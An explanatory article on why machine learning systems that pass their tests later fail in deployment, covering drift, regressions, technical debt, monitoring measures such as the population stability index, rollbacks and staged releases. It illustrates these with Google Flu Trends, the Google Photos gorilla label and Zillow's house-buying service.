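# Failures of machine learning systems after deployment, and the upkeep that keeps them safe

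## Why a learned system can pass its tests and later fail

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples instead of writing out rules. Programmers collect past cases with known answers and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a mathematical function, the model, until its outputs closely match those answers. Lenders use such models to score applicants, hospitals use them to flag patients at risk, and chatbots run on very large ones fitted to text. Ordinary code feeds the model data, thresholds or written instructions turn its output into an action, and people act on the result or overrule it. A *learned system* is the model together with the code, instructions and people around it. Its *deployment* begins when its outputs start to affect real users or decisions.

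Many learned systems do well in testing but badly some time after deployment. Sometimes the world has changed since the developers gathered their data, or an update has broken something that used to work. In other cases the fault was there from the start, but no test covered it.

### What a test score promises

A model might predict from a patient's measurements whether the patient has a certain disease. To build it, developers start with records of past patients for whom they know both the measurements (the inputs, x) and the right answer (y). They fit the model on most of these records, the training data. The fitting procedure compares the model's output with y, adjusts the model's numbers in the direction that lowers the average error, and repeats this many times. The developers then run the model on the remaining, held-out patients and count how often it is right.

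Developers test a model on held-out cases, which are not used in training, because a flexible model can match its training answers by fitting chance patterns in the training data that will not recur. Statisticians call this overfitting. A good score on held-out cases is evidence against overfitting, but that evidence weakens if developers repeatedly test versions on the same cases and pick the one that scores best.

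Suppose the pairs of inputs and answers come from a probability distribution p(x, y). The accuracy of a model f is then

A = Σ p(x, y) · 1[f(x) = y],

where the last term equals 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The test score is an estimate of A for the distribution that produced the test data. So the promise is conditional: if later cases come from the same distribution, and reach the model in the same form, it will be right about as often.

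A test score has a margin of error. If a model scores 91.5% on 1,000 test cases, the usual 95% interval runs from about 90% to 93%. The interval is much wider for a small group within the test. If 100 of the 1,000 cases are of a rare type and the model gets 60 of them right, its true rate on that type could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

### Drift in the inputs and drift in the answers

The distribution splits into two factors:

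p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x).

Here p(x) describes how often each input occurs, and p(y|x) describes how likely each answer is for a given input. *Drift* is a change in either after training. Researchers call a change in p(x) alone "covariate shift" and a change in p(y|x) "concept drift" or "concept shift".

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives an example of changed inputs in which developers train a vision model on daytime pictures and an operator uses it at night. What counts as a pedestrian stays the same, but the pictures differ in contrast and brightness.

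A model's accuracy can fall when the mix of inputs changes, even if every input is of a familiar kind. Suppose a model is right on 95% of common cases and 60% of rare ones. If 90% of cases are common, it scores 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. If the mix shifts to half common and half rare, it scores 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%. The share of wrong answers rises from 8.5% to 22.5%, although the model hasn't changed and the test correctly measured its accuracy on the earlier mix.

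Suppose instead that the 90/10 mix stays the same but the relation between inputs and correct answers changes. The answers are yes or no, and the correct answer has flipped since training for a random tenth of the common cases. The model's accuracy on common cases falls from 95% to 86%, because it now gets a tenth of the cases it used to get right wrong, and by luck gets a tenth of those it used to get wrong right. Its overall score drops to 83.4%. The inputs look the same as before, so only a comparison with fresh correct answers would show the loss.

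This happens in medicine. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) mentions revised treatment protocols, after which patients with the same measurements have different outcomes. Recorded answers can also change while the patients stay the same. For example, COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, and hospitals entered earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome.

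Changes in the relation between inputs and answers are probably harder to deal with than changes in the inputs. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) points out that a model of this sort estimates p(y|x), so when p(y|x) changes, everything the model has learned is out of date. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), input changes are more common in images, since people label different pictures consistently, while changes in the relation are more common in tables of records, which leave out variables that affect the answer.

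The same distribution can also be factored as p(y) · p(x|y), which matters when a disease becomes more or less common. If 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy people have a symptom, and 20% of patients are sick, a patient with the symptom has a 67% chance of having the disease. If only 5% of patients are sick, the chance is 30%. A model fitted in the first setting will therefore overstate the risk in the second, even though the symptom is just as common among sick people and among healthy people as before.

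Butler and colleagues write that in healthcare several parts of the distribution usually change at once, and that one statistical pattern can have several causes, each with its own remedy. In their hypothetical example, a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, works at one hospital and fails at another. The investigators see that the inputs differ and reweight the data, which barely helps. The hospitals use different monitoring equipment, so the investigators should have calibrated the measurements instead.

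Very large models can also fail after deployment. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks, notes that these models typically learn from a fixed body of data and can still make unacceptable errors when the data distribution shifts.

### Other routes to failure

A *regression* is a fault that an update introduces into something that worked before. It can occur even when average accuracy improves. Suppose a new version of the model above is right on 97% of common cases and 50% of rare ones. On the 90/10 mix its accuracy rises from 91.5% to 92.3%, but its accuracy on rare cases falls by ten percentage points. Regressions can also start outside the model. Many systems use a threshold that somebody set by hand to turn a score into an action, such as marking an email as spam. Refitting the model on new data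 may shift the scores up or down, so that the old threshold marks too many emails or too few.

A system can also fail because the data it receives in live use differs from the data it was trained on. A hospital model may be trained on body mass index measured by nurses and later run on figures reported by patients, which are less accurate. Or an input in the historical files may be missing in live use, so engineers use a substitute. These differences can arise even when nothing in the world has changed. Tests on historical files usually miss them because the test data was prepared the same way as the training data.

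Feedback can also cause a system to fail after deployment, because the system's actions change what happens next, including the data that developers later use to refit it. Two systems can affect each other even without a technical connection. If one model chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews beside them, improving one changes which of the other's selections people click on. Trading models at rival investment firms can also affect each other through the market.

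Some faults are present from the start, but testing does not reveal them. If the test data contain no cases of some type, the score cannot reflect how the system handles that type, however large the test. A related fault arises when two inputs are closely correlated but only one has a causal link to the answer. Training may give weight to the wrong one, and this will not lower the test score as long as the correlation holds. If the correlation later weakens, the system can fail because of both the gap in the tests and the drift in the data, and in practice it can be hard to say which to blame.

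### "Changing anything changes everything"

Much of this account of maintenance comes from *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google. They argued that learned systems are quick and cheap to build but expensive to maintain. "Technical debt" is a programmers' metaphor from 1992 for shortcuts that speed up work now but raise maintenance costs later. They argued that learned systems carry all the debts of ordinary software, plus others that arise because data influence how the system behaves.

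"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" argues that in such systems "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Engineers normally keep large programs manageable by dividing them into parts with fixed boundaries, so that they can alter one part and leave the rest alone. This is harder to do with a learned model, because it mixes its inputs together. If a model uses inputs x₁ to xₙ and the distribution of x₁ changes, the importance or weight of all the others may change as well, whether engineers retrain the model from scratch or let it adapt as it runs. Adding or removing an input can have the same effect. The paper also applies the principle to the settings of the learning procedure, the selection of the data and almost any other adjustment.

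Improving one part of a system can make the whole worse. If an upstream team corrects a badly calibrated signal without notice, a model trained on the old signal suddenly starts making errors. When a system combines several models, making one of them more accurate can make the whole less accurate if its remaining errors now coincide more often with those of the others. Engineers may also stack small correcting models on top of an existing one until improving any single layer damages the result. Other teams may also be using a model's output without having told anyone, so a change to the model affects systems its owners don't know about.

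The model is also a small part of the system. Sculley and colleagues estimate that learning code makes up at most 5% of a mature system that relies on general-purpose packages, and that the rest moves data in and out of those packages. In one of their examples, a company changes its product numbers and keeps both the old and new ones in the data to ease the transition. After a year, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old ones, and the model loses an input that it was still using for certain products.

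All this is testimony from experienced engineers. The paper doesn't count how often small changes cause large failures, and it says that technical debt has no strict metric. The slogan is more defensible if it means that engineers cannot tell from the code which changes are harmless, and so have to measure the behaviour of the whole system after each one. Taken literally, it is too strong, since plenty of changes do no noticeable harm.

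*Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents, which plan, call other programs and write to a memory they later read. A defect in traditional software can usually be reproduced, even when it is expensive to fix, but an agent's outputs are probabilistic and trigger actions in other systems. The organisation that runs the agent must therefore manage uncertain actions as well as code.

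### Google Flu Trends, 2008–2015

Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate from web searches how much influenza there was in the United States. The official measure came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which collects reports from doctors on the percentage of visits that involve influenza-like illness. The CDC published these reports after a delay of one to two weeks, while search counts were available within about a day.

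Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, describe how they built it. They took weekly counts of the 50 million most common queries and tested each query separately for how well it tracked the CDC percentage in nine regions, over 128 weeks between 2003 and 2007. The procedure used no prior knowledge of influenza. They then added up the best queries, trying different numbers of them, and found that 45 gave the best fit on weeks left out of the fitting. The top 100 included searches about high school basketball, which has its season in the same months as influenza. Performance fell steeply once they added the 81st query, "oscar nominations". The final model was a single line:

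logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(Q) + error,

where P is the percentage of doctor visits for influenza-like illness, Q is the share of all searches that went to the 45 queries, and logit(P) is the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P).

The Google Flu Trends team had held back 42 weeks per region, from March 2007 to May 2008, for a final test. On these weeks, the estimates had a mean correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. The test was good in one respect, because the held-out weeks came after the training weeks, as new weeks would in use. But the CDC supplied no data outside the influenza season, so nobody had fitted or checked the model on summer weeks, although it generated estimates for them. Cook, Conrad and colleagues, a team from Google and the CDC, later acknowledged in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (2011) that the five years of data also contained only seasonal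 outbreaks.

In the spring of 2009, a new strain of influenza, H1N1, spread from Mexico to the United States. Flu Trends missed the first wave. In *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) found that the model's national estimates stayed below the normal baseline from May to August. In New York City, influenza-like illness reached 14.3% of emergency department visits in the peak week, while the model's highest estimate for New York State was 1.4%.

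Cook and colleagues traced the miss largely to the choice of queries. Searches about complications of influenza, including the misspelling "pnumonia", made up 42% of the model's search volume. During the pandemic, people made fewer of these searches than the level of illness would have suggested, while searches for "symptoms of flu" kept tracking the official figures. In the notation above, p(y|x) had changed, so a given volume of bronchitis and pneumonia searches now corresponded to more illness than before. The season may also have contributed, since people may search differently when they fall ill in summer.

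Google launched a revised model in September 2009. It used about 160 queries, up from about 40 in the first model, and the share of their search volume that concerned influenza symptoms rose from 8% to 69%. Its developers had included the spring wave in the training data, so its good fit to that wave is weak evidence that it could predict new ones. Olson and colleagues compared both models with official figures, separating the weeks used for fitting from later ones. They measured the match with R², the share of the variation in one series that the other accounts for.

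| Area | First model, fitting period | First model, later weeks | Revised model, fitting period | Revised model, later weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Mid-Atlantic states | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| New York | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.77 |

The fit is worse in later weeks everywhere except for the revised model in New York, where the comparison uses the city's estimates instead of the state's. Even these figures overstate the system's accuracy, because two series can rise and fall together while one is twice as high as the other. This is roughly what happened in the 2012–13 season. R² for the country was 0.90, but Flu Trends put the peak at 10.6% of doctor visits against an official 6.1%, and its total for illness above the seasonal baseline was 2.7 times the official one. Assessments of the system's performance in 2009 differ for the same reason.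 Cook and colleagues relied mainly on correlation and judged that both models had performed well before and during the pandemic, though they also reported that the first model had underestimated the pandemic's size.

The overestimates had begun before that season. In *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) found that the estimate was higher than the CDC's in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. In the first week of 2012 it was about 65% too high. Google's engineers blamed news coverage, which they thought had led worried but healthy people to search for flu. Ginsberg and colleagues had foreseen that possibility in 2009. Lazer and colleagues found the explanation weak. The bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the pandemic of 2009 had also received heavy news coverage, and the errors of 2011–12 came before the spike in coverage. They thought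 changes to Google's own search engine were at least partly responsible. That is plausible, since changing the searches suggested to users also changes what they search for, but outsiders could not check because Google had not published the query list.

In 2013 Google changed its Flu Trends model to damp sudden spikes linked to the news. Lazer and colleagues report that over the next season the estimates were still too high in 23 of 31 weeks, and the peak estimate was about 30% too high. The errors followed a pattern from week to week, so recent CDC reports could have corrected part of them.

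A simple comparison shows how much accuracy Google gave up by leaving those reports out. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, tested the rule that this week's percentage will equal the one in the CDC's latest weekly report. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule was off by an average of 0.20 percentage points and Flu Trends by 0.38. These errors were calculated with figures the CDC had later revised, which helps the rule a little. With the figures as first published, where these survive, the rule was off by 0.27 points and Flu Trends by 0.42. The rule can't be used in countries without an official count, where Google had hoped Flu Trends would help.

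For the 2014–15 season, Google built a model that took in CDC data as the season went on. Stefansen (2014), in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, explained that engineers had retrained the earlier model only once a year and left it unchanged during the season. In August 2015 the company stopped publishing estimates. In *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015), Google presented this as a handover of the search data to research institutions and the CDC, and it told the trade outlet MobiHealthNews that it had not lost confidence in the accuracy of the data. The new model had run for only one season, too short a time to tell whether it would have stayed accurate.

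## How deployed systems are monitored, retrained and rolled back

Google could see how far off Flu Trends was because the CDC published the official figure a week or two later. Many operators wait much longer for the right answers, and some never get them. They still have to notice when a system goes wrong, find out why, and release a fix that doesn't break something else.

*Monitoring* means measuring a deployed system's inputs, outputs and results to notice faults. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into six stages. Engineers define what counts as normal, record what the system does, detect departures from normal, notify somebody, analyse the cause and respond. They then repeat the stages, because a changed system needs a new definition of normal.

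### From the log to the cause

A lender that uses a model to score loan applications, for example, logs each application's inputs as the model received them, the score, the decision, the time, and the version of the model and code. Later it adds the outcome, such as whether the borrower repaid. The operator of a chatbot logs messages and replies. The operator of an AI agent also logs each call to another program, since an agent can reach a correct answer through an unsafe action. Such logs contain personal data, so privacy rules limit what operators may keep.

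Engineers compare recent data with a baseline, usually the training data or data from a past period when the system worked well. Simple rules catch malformed data, such as an applicant aged 200, and statistical measures catch gradual shifts. When the correct answers are known, engineers compute accuracy, both overall and for important groups. Free text often has no single correct answer, so many operators have a second language model grade the replies. These grades only approximate the judgement of users or experts.

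The changes that monitoring detects depend on the baseline. If a retailer compares December's data with November's, it will find a shift every year. Comparing each week with the week before can miss a slow change that adds up over months.

When a measure crosses a threshold, software alerts the engineer on duty. A team that tests 200 inputs every day at the 5% significance level should expect about ten false alarms a day even if nothing has changed. Engineers who receive too many false alarms stop taking alerts seriously, a problem known as alert fatigue. But if they raise the threshold, they miss more real faults.

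To find the cause, engineers look at what changed shortly before the alert, such as a software release or a renamed data field. They split the errors by group, region and version. They can also run the logged inputs through the previous version of the model. If that version makes the same errors, the model update probably didn't cause them.

Tracing a fault to one part of a system is often the hardest stage of dealing with it. Of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed in 2026, 31 reported this difficulty, more than reported any other problem. A wrong output may start in the data preparation, the model, the servers or the application around them. The review distinguishes five layers of a system. None of the sources described monitoring that covered all five, and only eight covered four.

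### The population stability index

Lenders often use the population stability index (PSI) to measure how far the distribution of a variable has shifted. They divide the variable's range into bins and find the share of cases in each bin, both in the baseline (e, for expected) and in recent data (a, for actual). Then

PSI = Σ (a − e) · ln(a/e).

No term can be negative, because a − e and ln(a/e) always have the same sign. The index is 0 if the two distributions match, and it grows as they move apart. Suppose half of a lender's applicants used to be under 40, and now 70% are. Then

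PSI = (0.7 − 0.5) · ln(0.7/0.5) + (0.3 − 0.5) · ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.067 + 0.102 ≈ 0.17.

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the usual thresholds for the population stability index. A value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and above 0.25 a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper threshold at 0.2. By either rule, 0.17 is a small change, even though the share of older applicants has fallen by two-fifths.

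These cut-offs don't account for sample size, so chance alone can set off an alarm. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) uses the result that, if two samples of sizes n and m come from the same distribution, PSI divided by (1/n + 1/m) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than there are bins. With ten bins and 100 cases in each sample, the index averages about 0.18 when nothing has changed, and it exceeds 0.25 almost one time in five. With 10,000 cases in each sample, it averages about 0.002. A value of 0.05 would then be strong evidence of a real shift, even though it is below the usual cut-offs.

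A nearly empty bin can also dominate the index and cause a false alarm. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns of this and proposes a statistical test instead of fixed cut-offs. Its example is weak, since an income bracket that grows from 0.1% to 0.5% of bad borrowers adds only 0.006 to the index. But a bin that grows from 0.01% to 5% of cases adds 0.31, which is enough to trigger an alarm by itself.

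Even a large, real shift may be harmless. If the lender's model is equally accurate for younger and older applicants, the move from 50/50 to 70/30 does not change its overall accuracy.

The index also misses some harmful changes completely. When engineers compute it on the inputs, it measures only changes in p(x), so it cannot detect a change in p(y|x). In the earlier example, where the right answer flipped for a tenth of the common cases, the PSI of every input would be 0. The PSI of the model's outputs would also be 0, because an unchanged model gives the same outputs for the same inputs.

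### When the right answers come late or never

If a loan runs for a year, a lender may make a year of bad decisions before it has full results for the first of them. It never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so its repayment records cover only people the system approved. Acting on a model's output can also make the output impossible to check. For example, when a bank blocks a payment marked as fraud, it may never find out whether the payment was legitimate.

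Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) note in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* that engineers estimate performance from drift in inputs and outputs when they lack the right answers. The 2026 review found only two sources that monitored changes in the relation between inputs and answers. Operators can measure performance more directly by having experts label a random sample of recent cases, including cases that set off no alarm. This is expensive, and the estimates are not very precise. If experts label 200 cases a week and the model's true accuracy is 90%, the weekly estimate will usually fall between 86% and 94%.

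Without such checks, a system can fail silently. It keeps running and returns valid-looking outputs without error messages, but more of the outputs are wrong. The textbook chapter *ML Operations* gives the example of a retailer whose recommendation model at first raised sales by 15%. Six months later, sales were 5% lower than under the system it had replaced, and nobody had noticed because the monitors tracked only whether the servers were up. The chapter names no company and gives no source, so the example is not evidence of how often this happens.

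### Repairs, from quickest to slowest

Once engineers know roughly what is wrong, they can choose among several repairs.

| Repair | What the operator does | What it leaves unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| Scope restriction | Keeps the system out of the conditions in which it fails | The fault itself |
| Edited instructions or filters | Rewrites a chatbot's system prompt (its standing written instructions) or blocks certain inputs and outputs | The model's underlying tendency, which may return when users word a request differently |
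| Hotfix | Releases an urgent change to the code, outside the normal schedule | Faults in the model and its training data |
| Rollback | Returns to an earlier version | The earlier version's own faults, and any drift since its training |
| Retraining | Fits the model again on newer or corrected data | Causes outside the data, such as a badly chosen target or a bad threshold |
| Withdrawal | Shuts the system down and finds a substitute | Harm already done, and any faults in the substitute |

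A rollback takes minutes if engineers have kept the old version ready to run, but much longer if the data format has changed since that version was in use. Retraining takes hours for a small model and can take months for a very large one. Anyone with access can switch a system off in a moment, but an organisation that depends on it must first find another way to do the work.

The cause of a failure should determine whether to roll back or retrain. A rollback works well against a regression, because the earlier version did not have the fault. It does little against drift, because the earlier version learned from even older data. Retraining on recent data can help with drift, but it won't correct wrongful refusals if a lender has records only of the applicants it approved.

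Naveed, Grundy and colleagues asked 91 practitioners how long they take to identify and resolve a problem in a live system (*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*). Sixteen percent said less than a day, 44% said one to two days, and 39% said three days or more. The answers cover slow responses and overloaded servers as well as wrong outputs, but not faults that nobody noticed.

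### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

A quick fix can become permanent. In May 2015 Google released Photos, an app that labels the people, places and things in users' pictures. In late June a software developer, Jacky Alciné, posted on Twitter that it had labelled him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". A Google engineer replied within an hour and a half, according to the press report reproduced in Time.Graphics' *Google Photos Mistakenly Labels Black People ‘Gorillas’* (2015). Google removed the label and the ability to search for gorillas, a step the report described as temporary.

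The block was still there eight years later. *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (The New York Times, 2023) describes reporters' searches of a collection of 44 images. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos, but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although the collection contained all of them. The only primates it found were lemurs. Apple's app gave much the same results.

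Two former Google employees told the newspaper that the training data had included too few photos of Black people, and that too few employees had tried the feature before its release. Removing the label corrected neither problem. Google said it had since diversified its image data, but users could not check the result while the block remained. A person familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Google's Nest security camera also mistook some Black people for animals in internal tests years later, and that Google fixed this before users had access to the product.

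The block is defensible. Google's spokesman said the benefit of labelling apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, supported removing the label "at least for a while". People rarely need an app to find gorillas in their photos, and with billions of users even a very rare error would insult somebody. These reasons justify keeping the function off, but they are not evidence that Google has repaired the model.

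Google's image software may well be able to recognise gorillas. When the reporters gave Google Lens, a separate image search tool, a photo of a gorilla, it returned photos of other gorillas but did not name the animal.

The newspaper's test from May 2023 appears to be the latest one published. Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS*, an undated exhibit text, states that the block remains nearly a decade on, but reports no test. Since that test, Google has rebuilt the app's search around its Gemini models, so it is uncertain whether the app can find a gorilla in December 2026. The current app seems to block some words. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) relays a user's complaint that searches for "weed" and "cannabis" returned nothing, while "hemp" brought up the pictures.

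### Updates that raise the average and still do harm

Retraining goes deeper than a block, but it can create new errors. Suppose a new version of a model raises accuracy from 90% to 92%. The same cases, sorted by how each version handled them, might look like this:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 86% | 4% |
| **Old version wrong** | 6% | 4% |

Suppose a new version of a system raises accuracy from 90% to 92% because 6% of cases become right and 4% become wrong. If the system makes a million decisions a day, 40,000 of them are now wrong where the old version would have been right. That number can't be calculated from the two accuracy figures alone, because accuracy would also rise from 90% to 92% if 2% of cases became right and none became wrong, or if 10% became right and 8% became wrong.

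New errors do more damage if they fall mainly on one group of people or are more serious than the old ones. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, showed that an update can make a model more accurate and still worsen its users' decisions, because the model now errs in cases where they had learned to trust it. They measured an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's right answers that the new version still gets right. In the example above, this is 86/90, or about 96%. On three classification tasks, they found that ordinary training did not produce compatible updates, and they proposed a training procedure that penalises new errors.

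In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021) studied the same problem in image classification, calling newly wrong cases "negative flips". Their method trains the new model to stay close to the old one, with extra weight on the images the old one classified correctly. Both methods have to balance reducing new errors against overall accuracy.

Before a release, engineers can run the old and new versions on the same test set and look for cases that only the new version gets wrong. With 1,000 test cases, the update in the example would produce about 40 such cases, few enough to read one by one. Many teams also keep a collection of past failures and rerun it on every new version to catch old faults that have returned.

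### Shadow tests and staged releases

A test set may not resemble live use, so careful operators also run a shadow test, in which the new version receives copies of live requests while the old version continues to serve users. Engineers log the new version's outputs, but nobody acts on them. The test exposes crashes, slow responses and differences between live data and historical files.

A shadow test also reduces the amount of labelling needed. If the answers are yes or no, the two versions in the example disagree only on the 10% of cases where the new version corrects an error or introduces one, so experts can find out which version is more accurate by labelling only those cases. But a shadow test cannot show how people respond to the new outputs. In a chatbot conversation, for example, the user's next message depends on the old version's reply.

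In a staged release, the operator gives the new version to perhaps 1% of users, compares their results with everyone else's, and widens the release if nothing goes wrong. Both groups use the system on the same days, so a change in the outside world affects both and is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the update. The comparison works only if users are assigned to the groups at random. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale* adapts the population stability index to check this by testing whether users are spread evenly across the groups.

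If the update in the example were first tried on 1% of a million daily decisions, it would cause about 400 newly wrong decisions a day instead of 40,000. Rolling it back would also be easy because the old version would still be running. However, a short trial will miss harms that take months to appear, and a small one can miss rare faults.

Google released its rebuilt photo search in stages. Aspinall (2024), in *Improved search in Google Photos*, announced early access to Ask Photos, which uses Gemini to answer questions such as what the user ate on a trip. On June 3, 2025, he wrote that the release was "paused at very small numbers" because of problems with speed, quality and design (quoted in PhoneArena's *Gemini broke Google Photos search, and users aren't happy*). Users had told Google that simple searches such as "beach" or "dogs" should return more photos, faster. Google then built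 the classic search into the new one and resumed the release.

The pause limited how many people ran into the problem, but the wider release still drew complaints. Thurrott's *Google Photos now lets users disable Ask Photos search experience* reports that in March 2026 Google announced a switch that lets users roll back to the classic search.

### How well operators follow the cycle

In a 2025 review, Naveed and colleagues examined 136 studies, 100 from the formal literature and 36 from "gray" sources such as blogs and company white papers. They found that technical matters such as accuracy and drift received far more attention than fairness and other aspects of responsible use, and that the literature often overlooked the difficulties practitioners face.

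The 2026 review covered only monitoring in live systems. It drew on 37 academic and 57 gray-literature sources, found by searching four academic databases, arXiv and Google, screening 6,860 records, and following citations. Detection and alerts were largely automatic, but people still did most of the work of setting up monitors and finding causes. The automatic responses were mainly retraining and filters that block bad outputs.

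There is little evidence that monitoring works. Of the 78 sources in the 2026 review that presented a method or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and only nine reported tests in a live system. Many of the unevaluated tools came from vendors' websites. These figures cover only published work, and companies may run effective monitors that they never write about.

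The practitioner survey provides more direct evidence, but its sample was small and unrepresentative. Naveed and colleagues recruited 63 of their 91 respondents through social media and direct messages, and 28 through a paid survey platform. Respondents lived in 11 countries, with 35% in Pakistan, and two-thirds worked in teams of ten or fewer. Seventy-seven percent said they monitored their live systems. Forty-seven percent used automated methods, 19% monitored by hand and 9% relied on feedback from users.

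Seventy percent of survey respondents had met problems in live systems. The share was about three-quarters among those who monitored their systems and about half among those who did not. Teams that do not monitor may miss silent failures, which could explain the gap. But teams may also start monitoring because something has gone wrong, and the survey data are not enough to separate the two explanations.

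Only 34% of respondents, about 31 people, answered the question about difficulties with monitoring. The most common complaints, at 40%, were about extra work and cost, including alert fatigue from false alarms. Only 8% were about poor data or a lack of correct answers to compare predictions with. That share is surprisingly low given how much depends on those answers, but many teams may mainly monitor things they can measure immediately, such as response times.

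The two reviews and the survey share several authors, so their agreement on alert fatigue is not independent confirmation. In an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, discussed in the newer one, Zimelewicz and colleagues found that most models in live use were not monitored at all. Both surveys could be right, because a practitioner who monitors one model may leave several others unmonitored.

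## Zillow's automated house buying, 2018–2021

Zillow is an American company that runs property websites. Its best-known product is the Zestimate, a model's estimate of what a house is worth. In 2018 Zillow began buying houses through a service called Zillow Offers, using its pricing models to help decide what to offer. It paid owners in cash, renovated the houses and resold them. Zillow announced in November 2021 that it would close the service, after paying more for thousands of houses than it expected to get back.

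### From an estimate to an offer

An error in a Zestimate, Zillow's published estimate of a home's value, costs the company little. If the Zestimate is $15,000 too high, the owner may expect too high a price, but Zillow does not pay the difference. If Zillow buys the house at that price, it loses $15,000, plus the cost of holding and selling it.

Buying houses also required a harder prediction than the Zestimate, which estimates a house's value today. Zillow had to renovate each house before reselling it, so the business depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead, as Zillow (2021) explained on a call with investors that November. Zillow aimed to come within 2% of breaking even, in either direction, on the houses it sold, a margin of only $7,000 on a house that resells for $350,000. Rich Barton, Zillow's co-founder and chief executive, said the company had wanted to be a "market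 maker", which earns money by handling many sales, rather than bet on house prices.

### Which offers sellers accept

Suppose 300 houses are each worth $300,000, and a buyer's offers average $300,000, with some higher and some lower. Owners have some idea of what their houses are worth, so they accept high offers more often than low ones.

| Offer | Offers made | Offers accepted | Buyer's gain or loss per house | Total |
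|---|---|---|---|---|
| $285,000 | 100 | 5 | +$15,000 | +$75,000 |
| $300,000 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| $315,000 | 100 | 15 | −$15,000 | −$225,000 |
| **All** | 300 | 30 | −$5,000 | −$150,000 |

The average error over all 300 offers is zero, but the buyer overpays by an average of $5,000 on the 30 houses it gets. In general, if e is the error in an offer, a(e) is the probability that the owner accepts it, and the errors average zero, then

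average error of accepted offers = Cov(e, a(e)) / E[a(e)].

E is the average over all offers, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. The buyer therefore overpays whenever a higher offer is more likely to succeed.

The loss grows quickly with the size of the errors. If the offers are $270,000, $300,000 and $330,000 and acceptance follows the same trend, owners accept none of the lowest offers, 10 of the middle ones and 20 of the highest. The buyer still gets 30 houses but overpays by $20,000 on average, four times as much as before.

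Economists call this adverse selection when it happens because one side knows more than the other. An owner knows about a damp basement or noisy neighbour that may not appear in the model's data. A test on past sales would miss the problem because it measures errors across all the houses sold, while the buyer gets only those whose owners accepted its offer.

A buyer can compensate by offering less. In the first example, the buyer would break even again by cutting every offer by about $6,300, if owners kept responding in the same way, but would then buy about 24 houses instead of 30. A company that wants to grow quickly will be reluctant to do that.

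Barton said that only about 10% of serious sellers took Zillow's offer, so such selection could have been strong. Zillow's accounts do not show how much of its loss came from this selection.

Selective acceptance alone also cannot explain the timing, because sellers were just as free to refuse in the spring of 2021, when Zillow was earning more than it had planned. In the example, some offers are too high and others too low, but a wrong forecast for the whole market pushes every offer in the same direction, so buying more houses does not average out the error.

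### From record purchases to closure

House prices rose so fast in the first half of 2021 that they outpaced Zillow's forecasts, and the company resold houses for more than it had expected. On Zillow's *Z Q2 2021 Earnings Call* (2021) in August, executives told investors that they had strengthened their offers and that more sellers were accepting. The executives expected returns to move back towards the target in the second half of the year.

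Zillow's purchases then jumped to a record 3,805 houses in the second quarter (The Real Deal, 2021) and 9,680 in the third (Michigan Public, 2021). The remaining figures come from the company's filings, investor call and letter to shareholders, except for fourth-quarter purchases, which are an estimate based on the change in its stock of houses.

| Quarter of 2021 | Houses bought | Houses sold | Return on houses sold, before interest | Write-down on houses |
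|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 3,805 | 2,086 | +5.8% | None |
| Third | 9,680 | 3,032 | +2.4% | $304 million |
| Fourth | About 8,600 | 8,353 | −6.2% | $93 million |

Zillow made a profit on the houses it sold in the third quarter, even though it wrote down the value of its unsold houses by $304 million in the same quarter. According to Zillow's *Reported Consolidated Results* (2021), it had held the sold houses for an average of 74 days. Their results therefore mostly reflected offers from earlier in the year, which made resale results a late indicator of the losses. The losses appeared in the accounts when Zillow compared the cost of its unsold houses with the prices it now expected to get for them.

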